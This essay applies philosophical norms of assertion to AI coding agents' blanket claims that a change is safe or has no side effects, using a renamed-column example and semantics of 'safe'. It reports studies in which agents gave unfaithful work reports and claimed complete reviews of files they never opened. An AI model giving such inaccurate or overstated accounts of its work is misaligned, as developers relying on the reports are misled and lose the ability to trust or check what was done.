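# Norms of assertion and AI agents' blanket claims that an action is safe

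## Assertion, its norms and a running example

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true. A passenger asserts that the train stops at Crewe by telling another passenger that it does, but not by guessing that it does, supposing so while planning a journey, or reading the words aloud from a poster. A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may properly assert something. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued over whether the rule requires knowledge, good reasons, truth, or only belief.

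The argument applies to the reports of AI coding agents, which are programs built on language models that edit files, run commands and then write a summary for the person who set the task. Such a summary often contains a sentence like "This change is safe" or "This has no side effects". These are blanket claims, because they set no limit on where they hold, yet the agent has examined only part of its environment, meaning everything the change could affect, whether or not the agent can see it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who delegate long tasks rarely follow each step, so they rely mainly on the report to learn what the agent did. The researchers annotated 435 reports from real working sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure covers many kinds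 of claim, including miscounted files, so it is not a rate for safety claims alone.

### What asserting adds to saying

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili describe asserting as claiming that something is the case. This idea rests on a distinction they credit to the logician Gottlob Frege, between the content of an utterance and its force. The content "this change is safe" occurs in the question "Is this change safe?", in the conditional "If this change is safe, we can release tonight" and in the statement "This change is safe", but only the statement has assertoric force. The phrase "presents as true" does not fully define this force, because a guess also presents its content as true in some weaker sense, and the stronger sense is hard to explain without using the notion of assertion again. Part of the definition therefore has to come from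 contrasting assertion with guessing, supposing and reading aloud.

The contrast with reading aloud is sharper than it looks. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, set beside it a case in which the oddity disappears. A teacher asks a pupil, Robin, to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her comment clashes with nothing, since she merely read the first half. On the explanation that they adopt, to assert p is to represent oneself as believing p or as having grounds for it, and to read p aloud is to represent nothing of the kind. (Grounds are the evidence and background information on which a claim rests.)

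An agent that pastes the line "migration safe" from a tool's output into its report is in roughly Robin's position. An agent that writes "This change is safe" as its own conclusion looks much more like it is asserting something. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything at all, but we assume for now that it can in the cases below.

### One schema and four conditions

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, started the current debate by supposing that assertion has rules in the way that a game has them, and asking what the supposition would explain. He allowed that it is by no means obvious that assertion has any. The rule he looked for has this form:

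> One must: assert that p only if p has C.

The letter p stands for any claim, and C for a property that the theorist has to supply. There are four main candidates.

- The knowledge norm, which is Williamson's own answer: assert that p only if you know that p.
- The justification norm: assert that p only if you have adequate reasons for p, whether or not p is true.
- The truth norm: assert that p only if p is true.
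- The belief norm: assert that p only if you believe that p.

Each norm has its defenders. The knowledge norm is logically the most demanding. Someone who knows that p has a true belief that p and, on most accounts, adequate reasons for it, so an assertion that satisfies the knowledge norm also satisfies the other three. Satisfying one of those three doesn't guarantee knowledge, or that either of the other two is satisfied. A wild guess can be true, a person can have good reasons to believe something false, and people believe many things for no reason. The justification norm is a family of norms, because its defenders disagree about how good the reasons must be and whether the speaker must also believe what she says.

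The schema makes C a necessary condition of proper assertion, but perhaps not a sufficient one. It also doesn't cover everything that can be wrong with saying something. Someone who blurts out a friend's secret may know that it is true and still do wrong by being disloyal, but loyalty is not a norm specific to assertion. An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, just as a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. From here on, an assertion is "improper" if it breaks whichever norm is under discussion.

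Philosophers have objected to nearly every part of Williamson's larger view, on which the rule makes assertion the act it is. Pagin and Marsili collect many of the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*. Keith DeRose, who himself supports the knowledge norm, called the assumption that assertion has exactly one norm "little more than an item of faith". Pagin objects to the comparison with games because players seldom disagree about the rules and check the rule book when they do, whereas philosophers of assertion consult their intuitions and go on disagreeing. Herman Cappelen concludes from the way our expectations shift with context that "assertion" picks out no single kind of act. These are serious objections to a theory of what assertion is, but they matter much less when the schema is used to appraise reports. A software team could adopt any of the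 four conditions as a house rule for its agents and sensibly ask which reports broke it.

### Breaking a rule and deserving blame

People can break a rule without deserving blame, so an account of norms that treats every violation as blameworthy will misjudge many cases. Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion*, illustrate this with the card game Uno, where a player must call "Uno" when playing her penultimate card. If she stays silent, she has broken the rule, and the others may fairly say "You didn't call Uno!" But she may have one of three excuses: another norm took precedence (a killer will shoot her neighbour if she calls), the act was out of her control (her guru brainwashed her), or she didn't know she was breaking a rule.

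Ignorance excuses a violation only if the ignorance is itself blameless. A player who promised to read the rules beforehand but didn't cannot use her ignorance of them as an excuse. This condition matters a good deal for agents that have checked little. Kelp and Simion also argue for criticising even blameless violations, because other people copy what they see us do. It is therefore useful to point out a violation even when we don't blame the person.

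The distinction is used to defend the knowledge norm of assertion, which Kelp and Simion accept. Suppose someone looks out of the window in winter, sees white ground and says that there is snow outside. The ground is actually covered in foam left by a film crew she doesn't know about. What she said is false, so she did not know it, and her assertion is improper under the knowledge norm. Yet most people would not blame her. Critics take this as evidence that the norm is too demanding. Turri writes in *Objections and Replies* that reasonable assertions made without knowledge are probably the most popular and persistent objection to the knowledge account. Defenders of the norm reply that she broke it but has an excuse.

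A speaker can also satisfy a rule and earn no credit for it. Suppose a woman who has a cat tells a friend, meaning to deceive him, that she has no pet at home. Unknown to her, thieves took the cat that morning, so her statement is true and satisfies the truth norm. DeRose describes such cases by separating two kinds of propriety. An assertion has primary propriety if it in fact meets the norm, and secondary propriety if the speaker has reason to think that it does. Under the truth norm, the cat owner's statement has only primary propriety, while the remark about the snow has only secondary propriety.

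Not everyone accepts this division of labour. Mikkel Gerken complains that without a principled account of excuses, a theorist can rescue any norm from any counterexample by declaring the speaker excused. Kelp and Simion offer their three conditions as that account. Others object that if reasonably believing that one meets the norm is enough to entitle one to speak, the norm itself should mention reasonable belief, and talk of excuses becomes unnecessary. Pagin has also stressed a methodological problem, which is that we cannot tell from an intuition about a case whether it is "primary" or "secondary". A reader who feels that something is wrong with an agent's report does not yet know whether the report broke a norm, the agent was culpably careless, or both.

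### Insincere claims and ill-supported ones

A report can also be insincere or unsupported, and these are separate faults. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out, include one rule against saying what you believe to be false and another against saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence". A mechanic who tells a customer that the brakes are fine when he knows they are worn breaks the first rule. If he never looked at them and just assumes that brakes on a car this new must be fine, he isn't lying, but he breaks the second.

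It is much easier to show that an AI agent's claim lacks support than to show that it is insincere. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and compared what the agents claimed to have read with the record of what they had opened. They count a claim as an overclaim only if the agent's own record contradicts it. Their definition deliberately requires no inference about intent, so an overclaim might be a lie or an honest mistake. Among the runs in which the agent left at least one file untouched, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, though this does not show what, if anything, those agents believed.

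Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the agent's records contradict from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish. They add that a gap in support does not by itself show that a claim is false. Blanket claims of safety are typically of the second kind. Nothing in the agent's record contradicts "This has no side effects", but the record omits most of the places where a side effect could appear.

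### The renamed column

For example, an agent renames a column in a company's database. It updates every reference to the column in one repository (a single project's store of code) and runs the tests, which pass. It then reports, "This change is safe. It has no side effects." Another team runs a billing job, a program that uses the same database to send invoices. The agent cannot see this job, which might read the column under its old name. If it does, the job will fail the next time it runs.

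Such a mishap occurred in one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined. An agent changed a database to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the tests did not show that the code would restore missing indexes on a table that already had a composite key, and the code skipped that step.

For now, "safe" can mean that the renaming breaks no program that worked before it. A side effect is a change to the environment that an action causes beyond the intended one. The story has five versions, which differ in what evidence the agent had and in what was true outside the repository.

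| Case | What the agent relied on | What was true outside the repository | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A complete record of every program that reads the column | No program there read the column | True |
| B | The repository and its tests | The billing job used to read the column, but its team retired the job last week | True |
| C | The repository and its tests | No program there ever read the column | True |
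| D | The repository and its tests | The billing job still reads the old name, and breaks | False |
| E | A record that looked complete but had a fault nobody could have noticed | A program missing from the record reads the old name, and breaks | False |

The report is worded the same way in every case, and the agent sincerely believes it, so far as it believes anything. The cases differ in whether the report is true and in its coverage, which is the extent to which the agent's grounds bear on every part of the environment that the claim is about. Coverage is complete in Case A. In Cases B, C and D, the grounds bear only on the repository, but the claim is also about the environment outside it.

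The agent cannot distinguish Cases B, C and D, even by rereading its own record, because the commands, test results and report could be identical in all three. A norm that depends only on the agent's grounds and beliefs must therefore treat the three cases alike, while a norm that also depends on the facts can separate them. The agent also cannot distinguish Case A from Case E, since the faulty record in Case E gave no sign of its fault.

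The agent's claim is true in both Case B and Case C, but in Case B the margin was about a week. If the agent had done the same work two weeks earlier, the same tests would have passed and it would have made the same report, but the billing job would have broken. Philosophers call such a claim a lucky truth, because the speaker could easily have been wrong on the same grounds. Case C involved no such near miss, although the agent had no more evidence of that than it had in Case B.

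The agent's claim is false in both Case D and Case E, but the cases differ in how far the agent can be excused. By stipulation, nobody could have noticed the fault in Case E, so the agent's ignorance is as blameless as that of the woman who mistook foam for snow. In Case D, someone might ask why the agent did not check whether other teams used the column, or at least say that it had not checked.

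The agent could easily have mentioned it. "I updated every reference in this repository and its tests pass; I have not checked programs outside it" is true in Cases B, C and D, and the agent had grounds for all of it. The agent instead made the larger claim, which was also true in Cases B and C. In those two cases the agent did not lie, nothing broke, and a developer who relied on the report came to no harm. Is the report nonetheless improper in Cases B and C, and if so, why?

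## Whether an AI agent's report is an assertion

A norm of assertion applies only to assertions. A kitchen timer that rings two minutes early has malfunctioned, but it hasn't broken the knowledge norm. If an agent's report is more like a timer's ring than a colleague's statement, then "This change is safe" cannot be an improper assertion in any of the five cases, and whatever is wrong with it in Cases B and C must be something else.

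### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if it meets two requirements. First, its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. Second, those it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model that has only been pre-trained to predict the next piece of text fails the first requirement, since the purpose of its outputs is only to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn allow that further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they think such a model still fails the second requirement.

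The function of a coding agent's closing summary depends on how the agent was trained. The summary looks descriptive, since developers read it to find out what happened and would soon stop if they learned nothing from it. But if training rewarded the agent for passing tests and pleasing users, and never for accurate summaries, the summary's function may be to please users.

It is harder to show that an agent can be sanctioned. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) sets out three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanction: people keep track of the entity's credibility, the entity is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the entity. Suppose the developer in Case D finds out about the broken billing job. She can correct the agent, double-check everything it writes from then on, or replace it with a rival product. She is keeping track of its credibility.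 The agent is also sensitive to this in a way, because it changes course when she corrects it and because human ratings shaped its behaviour during training. But if she replaces the agent, it is the vendor that loses a customer. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that the agent would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its environment, for the loss to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current systems meet either condition.

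They support this last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, yet it doesn't seem to assert anything.

The condition is still open to doubt. A man with an hour to live who tells a nurse where he hid his will has nothing to lose by being wrong, but he is surely making an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they require only that the speaker be the kind of being to whom credibility can matter, and the man is. That reply is fair, but it means that whether an agent's report is an assertion depends on whether the agent has interests, which no developer can find out from the report or the code.

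### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions is too strong to dismiss. Chatbots stay in use partly because they are informative. They also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending. Researchers who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume that it presents some of its output as fact, and they don't complain about false sentences in a short story they requested. Finally, much like people who make assertions, chatbots defend a claim when challenged, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it when someone shows that it lacks support.

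Williams and Bayne collect four objections to the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to represent what their hearers think, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. The last objection includes Butlin and Viebahn's point about sanction.

Williams and Bayne's solution is to treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something like asserting, although she only partly grasps the word, her parent's mind and the norms. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do it too, though with a different mix of abilities. On this view, many of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant features in part. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree because they doubt that anything can be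 a speech act "in part, or to some degree".

The comparison with children also suggests how to treat a faulty report. A parent who hears a toddler call a rhinoceros a dinosaur corrects the child but does not think the child has done wrong. Williams and Bayne similarly propose that we can assess chatbots against our norms even if we cannot sanction them in the full sense. This proposal fits the distinction between breaking a rule and deserving blame. It would let a developer call the report in Case D improper without blaming the agent.

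### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models cannot assert at all. On this account, asserting means exercising an ability to pass on knowledge as the best human assertions do, and only those who can speak cooperatively have this ability. A cooperative speaker, in Grice's sense, fits what she says to the purpose of the conversation. Almotahari argues that this takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to speak accordingly, and that models cannot speak cooperatively because they lack it.

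Almotahari argues that models lack respect for their users, mainly on the grounds that users owe them none. In a joint undertaking that depends on cooperation, he says, respect creates a duty to return it, so a user would owe respect to a chatbot that respected her. His example is that someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing, though she would owe a friend an apology or an explanation for walking away while the friend was speaking.

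A defender of AI assertion might concede that models don't make assertions but suggest that they perhaps make "quasi-assertions", which serve the same purpose. When a computer makes an airport announcement, for example, passengers seem to learn the gate from it just as they would from an employee. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do that either. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, closer to a reliable clock or the signals of macaques.

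The weak step in Almotahari's argument is the one from the claim that we owe models no respect to the claim that they have none for us. He suggests that we owe them none because nobody can hurt them by making them "feel small". In that case an agent might reliably give its user's goals their proper weight and still have no claim to her respect, simply because it can't be hurt in this way. Almotahari would deny that this disposition is respect, since on his account real respect brings a claim to reciprocity. But then much of the conclusion follows from how he defines respect. He also reserves "assertion" for one way of transmitting knowledge, and allows that people use the word more widely for any declarative speech. His argument leaves open whether an agent asserts in the broader sense of presenting something as true.

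### Speaking through the system

An AI agent may only appear to speak. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no communicative intentions and does not follow linguistic conventions, but that they have meaning within a game of make-believe that its users play. People can still learn from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where Crotone is. Similarly, a developer could pretend that her agent is a colleague and learn from its text that the tests passed. Mallory compares this with learning from scientific instruments.

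Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot no different from a pocket calculator, except that it has better props. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a related theory by Quentin Ruyant, who limits it to systems that do not learn from direct contact with the world. The theory may therefore not cover coding agents whose training included running programs and seeing whether they worked, since they have had at least some such contact. Ruyant also grants that generated text can become a real email, program or piece of scientific prose when a person adopts it. A developer who pastes "This change is safe" into her release notes has therefore asserted it, whether or not the agent did, and the norms of assertion apply to her and her grounds for the claim.

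On the proxy view, someone else asserts through the machine from the start. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Green and Michel describe a police department that implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues.

The view works less well for the renamed column. Nobody at the company that built the model has heard of this database, so it is hard to see how the company could have claimed that renaming one of its columns is safe. It is just as hard to attribute the claim to the developer who set the task, since she reads the report to find out whether the change is safe. A team might settle the matter by announcing that it vouches for everything its agents report, as the police department implicitly does, but most teams haven't done so. Butlin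 and Viebahn add a more general problem, which Williams and Bayne also discuss. A proxy that only reads from a script is a mere conduit, but one with some freedom in what to say is itself making claims about what its principal thinks, which brings back the doubts about whether it can assert. A coding agent has this freedom because it composes its own reports.

### Belief, knowledge and sincerity in a program

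The four norms differ widely in how much of a mind they require a speaker to have. The truth norm requires none, and a justification norm that grounds alone can satisfy requires very little, since a coding agent's grounds are mostly on record as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results it got. The belief norm, the knowledge norm and some versions of the justification norm require the speaker to have beliefs.

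One could say that an agent believes a claim if it has an internal state that represents the claim as true and guides what the agent writes and does. An agent that believed the renaming was harmless would report that it was safe, and would delete the old column without hesitation if asked to tidy up. Some evidence suggests that models have states of roughly this kind. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two models from the LLaMA family, in which a pattern of internal activity tracked whether an input statement was true. Shifting the activity along this pattern made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers urge caution about such results and treat belief as a matter of degree.

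On this reading, a report is sincere if it matches the state that guides the agent's other behaviour, and insincere if it conflicts with that state. The agent knows that the change is safe if the state is also accurate and connected to good enough evidence. These notions of sincerity and knowledge are thin, but they don't require consciousness. They are hardest to apply to blanket claims. An agent may have a state that tracks the truth of a short statement, but if it has never represented any program outside its repository, it may have no state that concerns the billing job. It is unclear whether such an agent believes that nothing outside the repository will break, or has merely written a sentence that implies it.

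Zheng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested expect a human speaker to assert only what she believes, whether or not her evidence justifies it. This is evidence about how models interpret other speakers, but it doesn't show much about whether the models themselves have beliefs.

### Answering for the claim after the session ends

Commitment accounts avoid most of these questions about minds because they define assertion by the commitments a speaker takes on. Robert Brandom holds that someone who asserts a claim accepts responsibility for justifying it if challenged, and licenses others to repeat it and reason from it. John MacFarlane also stresses a commitment to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be untrue. He adds a possible further commitment to accept responsibility if someone relies on the claim and it proves untrue.

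An agent can do much of this during the session. If the developer asks why the change is safe, it can point to the tests, and if she mentions the billing job, it can withdraw the claim. But a claim that something is safe is largely about what will happen later, usually after the agent has gone. In Case D, the billing job might fail three weeks after the session closed. The agent would not be there to withdraw the claim, and its report would still be in the project's history for the next developer to rely on.

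An agent's report may be an assertion even if the session that made it has ended and can't answer for it. A surveyor who dies the week after certifying a roof has still made a claim. But the surveyor could have expected to answer for it, while an agent's session was always going to end. A team could open a new session, show the model the old record and ask it to defend or withdraw the claim. The new session would have to work from the record, like an accountant who takes over her predecessor's books. That can be adequate, but the accountant inherits the duty to correct old errors from a firm that outlasts them both. For an agent, somebody has to take on the firm's role by keeping the records, checking past claims against later failures and sending out corrections.

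Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum (here, the people its work affects) if they can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. Once an AI agent's session is over, the stored record can supply the information and a new session can discuss it in a limited way, but only the vendor or the team can be sanctioned. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* similarly concludes that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but is not a speaker who takes responsibility. On a strict commitment account, the agent therefore asserts only in part, and the rest of the commitment falls to its deployer or to nobody.

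### What people say about robots that lie

Ordinary speakers seem not to share most of these doubts. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that "can take its own decision". A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to see anyone, so he says she is not in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office, and in others she has just left without Ken knowing.

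When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a robot or a human. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than a fifth thought that an accidentally true statement had actually deceived the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human, and they blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true. By contrast, *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) states that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", since their design and data determine exactly what they output. That reason is not sufficient, because a person's brain and upbringing may also determine what he says, and he can still lie.

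Kneer's result shows how people use the word "lie", and the study's design made it easy to apply the word to a robot. The story states what Ken, the robot, thinks, so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can think. Ken is also insincere, whereas the usual problem with a blanket claim is that the agent checked too little.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a story closer to the renamed column example, because it concerns a side effect. Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The twelve versions of the story varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the season was dry, and many people fell ill, or rainy, and nobody did. The 513 participants' judgements of how wrong the action was depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew, and the type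 of agent made no overall difference. Blame also depended mostly on knowledge, although participants blamed the robot somewhat less. Participants could also choose more guarded descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but they did not favour these for the robot any more than for the human.

Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not know, which is the agent's position in Case D. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

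More recent work from Kneer's group suggests that people hold chatbots to a stricter standard than they hold other people. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport which gate their flight leaves from. If a person at the counter had a good reason to say "Gate 42", participants accepted the answer even when it was wrong. From a chatbot, they accepted only correct and truthful information. Developers who felt the same way would excuse a human colleague in Case E but not an agent. The university gives no percentages and does not say how participants rated a chatbot's lucky guess, which would be the nearest match to Cases B and C.

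Full studies of assertion norms for chatbots are still in preparation, according to HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of the group's international project on norms in human-AI communication. The published results concern related questions. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that in hard trade-offs, people wanted the fair option chosen over the one with the greatest overall benefit more often when an AI system was deciding than when a human was. Voinea and colleagues (2026) argued that companies can bear responsibility for harm their chatbots contribute to, because the companies keep meaningful control over the chatbots after release.

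### The report as an instrument

Even if the sceptics are right and agents assert nothing, the developer still reads the report and acts on it, much as a driver acts on a fuel gauge. People judge gauges by standards that resemble the norms of assertion. A gauge should read "full" only if the tank is full, which corresponds to the truth norm, and only if its sensor works and measures the whole tank, which corresponds to a justification norm. The knowledge norm corresponds to the requirement that a driver who trusts the gauge should come to know how much fuel she has. Only the belief norm has no counterpart, because a gauge has no beliefs. Blame and excuse apply to the people who made the gauge and the people who chose to rely on it, not to the gauge itself.

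A fire panel might show "All clear" for an entire office building although its sensors cover only the ground floor. On a day without a fire, the display is correct, as the agent's report is in Cases B and C. A competent inspector would still fail the panel and ask its installers why the display includes floors that it cannot monitor.

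## What "safe" and "no side effects" say

The fire panel's installers could argue that "All clear" only ever referred to the ground floor. Someone could similarly defend the agent in Case D, where the billing job breaks, by arguing that "This has no side effects" was only about the repository. If so, the statement was true. We have to settle what the agent's report claims before we can apply a norm to it.

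### A universal negative

Written out in full, "This has no side effects" has the following form:

> For every x in D, the action does not alter x beyond the intended change.

D is the domain, the collection of things that the claim is about. *Generalized Quantifiers* defines "no A is B" as true if the set of As and the set of Bs have no member in common, always relative to a universe of things under discussion. If S is the set of things that the action alters beyond the intended change, the claim is that nothing in D is also in S (D ∩ S = ∅).

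A single broken program in D therefore makes the claim false, however many others still work. The claim also becomes stronger as D grows, because a claim about a larger domain entails the same claim about any part of it, but not the other way round. The agent could use the same sentence for any of these domains:

| Domain D | What the claim covers | In Case D |
|---|---|---|
| The edited file | The rest of the code in that file | True |
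| The repository | Every file in the project | True |
| The company's systems | The billing job and other teams' programs as well | False |
| The outside world | Customers, their banks and anyone else the systems reach | False |

D also extends over time, since a program that prepares the annual accounts might not break until spring.

The "intended" change has to be the one the developer asked for, because she wants to hear about any other change. If the agent's own intentions counted, an agent that deliberately deleted a backup to free up space could deny that the deletion was a side effect.

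### Who fixes the domain

A plumber fixing a dripping sink tightens a joint, watches it for a minute and says, "No leaks." She is talking only about the sink. Philosophers call this implicit limit quantifier domain restriction. *Is it too much to Ask, to Ask for Everything* (2006) gives a comic example of someone ignoring it: a teenager hears "Everyone is tired, let's get to bed" and asks whether that means everyone in the universe.

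In *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, Stanley and Szabó (2000) argue that the restriction is part of what the speaker says, rather than something the hearer works out afterwards. On this view, what the plumber said is true even if the house next door is flooded. Likewise, if D was tacitly the repository, the report in Case D was literally true and satisfied the truth norm. But they deliberately leave open what determines which collection D is, and the verdict on Case D depends on that.

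Bianchi (2006), in *Nobody Loves Me*, discusses a story by the philosopher Christopher Gauker in which two children have different domains in mind. Suzy is playing with her marbles on her bedroom floor when Tommy comes in and says that all of the red ones are his. He is thinking of the marbles in his own room, which are his. Suzy cannot know this, so she looks at the marbles in front of her and tells him he is wrong.

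Gauker thinks the domain depends on the facts relevant to the aims of the conversation, whether or not the speakers are aware of those facts. In *Zero tolerance for pragmatics* (2008), Gauker maintains that the speaker's intention never helps to determine the context. Bianchi replies that intentions count, but only if a hearer in normal circumstances could work them out from the surroundings, the earlier conversation and shared background knowledge. Tommy's private thought about his own room fails this test, but if the children had spent the afternoon playing with his marbles there, his remark would have been about those marbles. Von Fintel (1997) also says that someone can think language serves to express thoughts without equating the domain with whatever the speaker has in mind.

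The two accounts agree about many reports. If the developer asked only whether the renaming had broken anything in this repository, then D is the repository and the report in Case D is true. But if she asked whether she could safely release the change tonight, her purpose covers everything that uses the database, and she would not be able to tell from the conversation that the agent had excluded other teams' programs. D then includes the billing job, and the report is false.

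D is harder to identify when neither the developer nor the agent knows that another team uses the database. The billing job still belongs in D, because people can talk about a group without knowing all its members. A host who says that all the guests have eaten is wrong if one of them is asleep in the garden and hasn't eaten, even if everyone at the table has forgotten him. Similarly, "everything that uses this column" includes the billing job whether or not anyone in the conversation has heard of it. The agent's claim can therefore cover things outside its model, which is the part of the environment that it represents and reasons about.

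An agent's claim that an action is safe can apply beyond the repository, even if the developer who gave the agent access knows that the repository is all it can see. Similarly, everyone knows that a weather forecaster has instruments in only a few places, but when she forecasts a dry day for the county, she is also talking about the fields in between.

### Why "safe" behaves like "clean"

"Safe" expresses a universal negative. In *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, Rotstein and Winter (2004) call "safe" and "clean" total adjectives, and "dangerous" and "dirty" partial ones. On their account, something safe has no danger, just as a clean knife has no dirt on it, whereas something dangerous or dirty need only have some.

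In a test by the linguist Yoon, some of the toys in a nursery are dirty. The answer to "Are the toys dirty?" is yes, but the answer to "Are the toys clean?" is no, because all of them would have to be clean. By the same test, if an agent makes twelve changes and one of them breaks the billing job, the changes are not safe.

What counts as "no dirt" depends on the context. Rotstein and Winter observe that cloth with no visible spots is clean enough to wear, but a nurse needs sterile cloth for a bandage. The threshold for "no danger" presumably also differs between a hobby website and a hospital's records. Something can also be neither safe nor dangerous. Rotstein and Winter's example is a bumpy road that is certainly not safe but is only "almost dangerous", because a careful driver could cope with it. "Not dangerous" is therefore a weaker claim than "safe".

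"Safe" and "no side effects" can also come apart. If a developer asks an agent to delete the customer records and it deletes exactly those, there are no side effects, but the action may be very dangerous. Conversely, a change that happens to speed up another team's searches has a side effect and may be perfectly safe. The two claims stand or fall together in Cases A to E only because the one side effect in question is a broken program. (People also use "safe" to give permission, as in "safe to merge", but here it describes the change.)

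### How much danger is compatible with "safe"

Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguish absolute from relative safety in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Something is absolutely safe from a harm if there is no risk of that harm, and relatively safe if the risk is low enough to tolerate. Air travel is safe only in the relative sense. An agent that calls its change relatively safe claims less, but its claim still covers everything in D. In Case D the billing job is certain to fail, so the change is not even relatively safe unless the company can tolerate missing invoices.

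A software team could avoid the question by calling any change safe if it passes the tests. By that definition, the change in Case D would be safe even though it stops the invoices. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, observes that safety is often defined indirectly like this, through the processes and classifications of safety engineering, and that the subject remains unclear as a result.

Möller, Hansson and Peterson also argue that uncertainty itself counts against safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one technical sense in which a decision involves "risk" if the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" if they are not. Suppose engineers estimate that two bridges have the same small chance of collapsing, but one estimate rests on fifty years of records and the other on a hurried guess. Most of us would think the first bridge safer, because the guess could be badly wrong.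 If safety were simply the opposite of risk, the bridges would be equally safe by these estimates.

Another argument, from Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making*, is that we cannot fully explain several common principles of safety engineering if safety means only reducing risk. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) draws one such principle from the Titanic, which is that watertight compartments do not justify carrying fewer lifeboats. Lifeboats are useful partly because the calculations about the hull might be wrong.

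If Möller, Hansson and Peterson are right, the agent's ignorance of other teams' programs might make the change itself less safe, as well as making the agent less entitled to call it safe. "This change is safe" could then be false in Cases B and C, although nothing broke. Similarly, someone who crosses a busy road blindfolded does not cross safely, even if she reaches the other side unharmed. In this respect "safe" is not quite like "empty", since a box can be empty whether or not anyone has looked inside. The road example fits Case B, where the job had only just been retired, better than Case C, which is more like crossing a road that was closed to traffic all along.

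In Cases A to E, "safe" keeps its original, narrower meaning, under which an action is unsafe only if it breaks a program. Under a broader meaning, the reports in Cases B and C might be false by definition, and then we could not use them to show whether a true report can be improper.

### Whether anyone means it literally

Taken literally, "This has no side effects" is almost always false. Renaming a database column, for example, also adds a line to the database's log and makes last night's backup out of date. No developer would complain about these effects, so perhaps nobody means such claims literally, and it is pedantic to hold an agent to the literal meaning.

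Lasersohn's *Pragmatic Halos* (1999) offers a theory of this kind of loose talk. If someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock and she arrived fifteen seconds later, the statement is strictly false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. Lasersohn proposes that context surrounds an expression's literal meaning with a "halo" of alternatives that differ from it only in ways people can ignore. On this theory, the line in the log is a difference that a developer can ignore, and the reports in Cases A, B and C count as true when such differences are ignored.

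But the halo doesn't cover every small or rare exception. In another of Lasersohn's examples, attackers are waiting for a town's people to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough to the truth if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the few who are awake are standing guard. In a sleep experiment that fails unless every subject is asleep, "The subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions. The billing job is like one of the guards, because the company can't send invoices without it, even though it may be one program among thousands.

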